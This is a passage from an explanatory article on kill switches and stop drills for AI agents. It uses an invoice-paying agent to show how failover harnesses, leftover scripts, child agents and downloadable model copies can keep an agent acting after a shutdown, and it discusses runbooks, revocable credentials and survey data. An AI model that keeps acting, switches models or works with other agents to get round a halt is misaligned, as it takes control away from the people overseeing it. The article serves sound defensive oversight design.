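
Shutting down a model can also fail to halt an agent. Suppose the invoice harness switches to a second provider whenever its usual model is unavailable. If the first provider shuts its model down because it has become dangerous, the harness treats this as an outage and switches to the other model. That model takes over the same queue, including the forged invoice, and perhaps a conversation that the first model has already corrupted. A harness should therefore distinguish safety shutdowns from outages and wait for a person after a safety shutdown.

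| What somebody stops | Who can do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | The company that runs it | Payments the bank has already accepted |
| One customer's access to a model | The model's provider | Scripts the agent started, and the agent itself if it can switch models |
| A provider's whole service | The provider, perhaps under a government order | The same, and copies of the model that others run |
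| Every copy of a model | Nobody, if people can download it | Copies that nobody has found |

The last row gives the main technical objection to a universal switch. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, so somebody would have to find it all before shutting it down. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security compares the idea to shutting down the internet globally. He recommends that companies control their own agents and defend their systems against everyone else's.

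Other practitioners quoted there suggest ways to do this. Brian Trzupek of DigiCert advises companies to list their agents, divide them into small groups and give each agent's work an identity whose access they can revoke. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular favours credentials that expire, like the 60-second payment permission described earlier. He would also send tool calls through a gateway that checks for sudden bursts of calls, unusually large data requests and repeated permission refusals.

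It may also be unclear who has the right to stop an agent. If the invoice agent is part of accounting software, both the vendor and the company could have good reason to stop it. The vendor may be the first to learn of a fault that affects many customers, while only the company knows which of its payments are urgent. A contract could let either of them halt the agent but require the company's consent to restart it.

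### Falling back or stopping

Practitioners disagree about how much failure handling should rely on stopping the agent. AWS, whose cloud service many companies use to run agents, advises preferring another method or human review over termination once retries run out, because its priority is to keep the service available with little manual work.

AWS's guidance sorts failures by whether a retry could help, which omits the failures that matter most for the invoice agent. If the agent pays a forger, the call succeeds and there is nothing to retry. The guidance mostly concerns tools that don't work, whereas a critical failure may involve tools that work perfectly, so it conflicts less with halting than it first appears. Human review is also compatible with a halt if the agent takes no further action while the reviewer decides. The guidance does conflict with halting when the fallback is another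 way to perform the same commit action.

Broad shutdowns are also criticised for the economic harm they could do. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio argues in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that losing a model could disrupt many companies' workflows overnight, and that triggering a switch too aggressively or without clear standards could damage the economy. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. He still sees value in a switch, because customers could verify it instead of trusting vendors' claims. Barlet also thinks clear requirements could make companies more willing to adopt AI.

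These forecasts come from people who sell security products, but the June suspension shows that such a disruption is possible. That gives companies a reason to prepare for working without their agents, but little reason to avoid halting a single agent, since doing so delays only one company's payments.

AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends writing an emergency procedure, called a runbook, for when an agent fails. The runbook should state when staff take over from the agent, how they do the work by hand, which credentials they need, whom they should call and when the agent can resume. AWS recommends training more than one or two people and keeping offline copies, because staff can't read instructions stored on the system that has failed. Staff should talk through the procedure every quarter and carry it out in a test environment twice a year.

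Such a runbook reduces the cost of halting, so a company that can manage for a day without its agent can stop it on weaker evidence. If the runbook reduces the harm from late payments from $500 to $100 per halt, the halting threshold in the earlier example falls from 3% to 1%.

AWS's example triggers include an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes and a complete outage lasting 5 minutes. These wouldn't be enough for halting an agent, because a single forged invoice would set off neither. Triggers for a halt need to be based on the possible damage, and one payee mismatch may be enough.

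### Proving that an agent can stop

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that an agent should have no access to systems until it has passed a stand-down drill. In the drill, the organisation orders the agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer reach any system. Agents that work together must take the drill together, because testing them separately can miss what they can do as a group. The July incident demonstrated this.

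The article's argument is about agents' access, although it describes the goal as being sure that they will obey. An agent's agreement to stop gives little protection if it can still use its tools. A drill should therefore measure what happens at the bank and in the database.

AWS's exercises are no substitute, because they rehearse doing the work without the agent and don't establish whether the agent has stopped. For the invoice company, a stop drill could go as follows, in a copy of the system with a simulated bank:

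1. Start the agent with a full queue, two child agents, a payment scheduled for the next morning and a script that makes payments of its own.
2. Have somebody on the normal duty roster, with no advance warning, order the halt.
3. Record the time of the last payment the simulated bank accepts.
4. Wait until the next morning and check that the scheduled payment hasn't gone out.
5. Restart the server and check that the agent stays halted.

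Planting a forged invoice, as in the earlier test of the payee check, tests whether the system detects a failure. This drill starts when a person gives an order, so it can succeed even if every monitor is broken, and a company therefore needs both kinds of test.

A few successful drills prove little about reliability. If a stop works in *n* independent drills, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

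1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is 78% for two drills a year and about 1% for 300. Software can run the technical part every night in the test copy, so 300 drills take less than a year, though they must vary enough to count as independent. The slower drills that involve people can stay at two a year, since they are meant to find outdated phone numbers and missing authority more than to estimate a rate. Even 300 successes don't cover differences between the copy and the live system, such as a bank key that exists only in the live one.

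### How many firms have a tested stop

ITPro reports that Kiteworks, a company that sells data security software, surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals for a report published in July 2026. Of these, 79% worked for organisations without a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast.

If the sample were random, sampling error could shift the 79% by about 4 percentage points, but the question's wording and the survey's sponsor are bigger concerns. The question combines having a switch, having tested it and being able to use it in real time. A company with a working but untested switch would therefore count among the 79%, so the figure doesn't show that four in five organisations can't stop an agent. The sponsor, Kiteworks, benefits if companies worry about their controls. A compliance officer answering the survey may also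 not know what the engineers have built.

An independent survey could separate these points by asking who can halt each agent, when they last did so in a drill, and how long it took for the last action to stop. It would also need to ask whether the organisation has a complete list of its agents. The Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer claimed, when announcing the Stop Rogue AI Act, that most organisations have no reliable way to know how many unauthorised agents run in their systems. This claim is a sponsor's argument for a bill, not a measurement. If it is right, though, even some of the 21% with a tested shutdown can use it only on the agents they know about.
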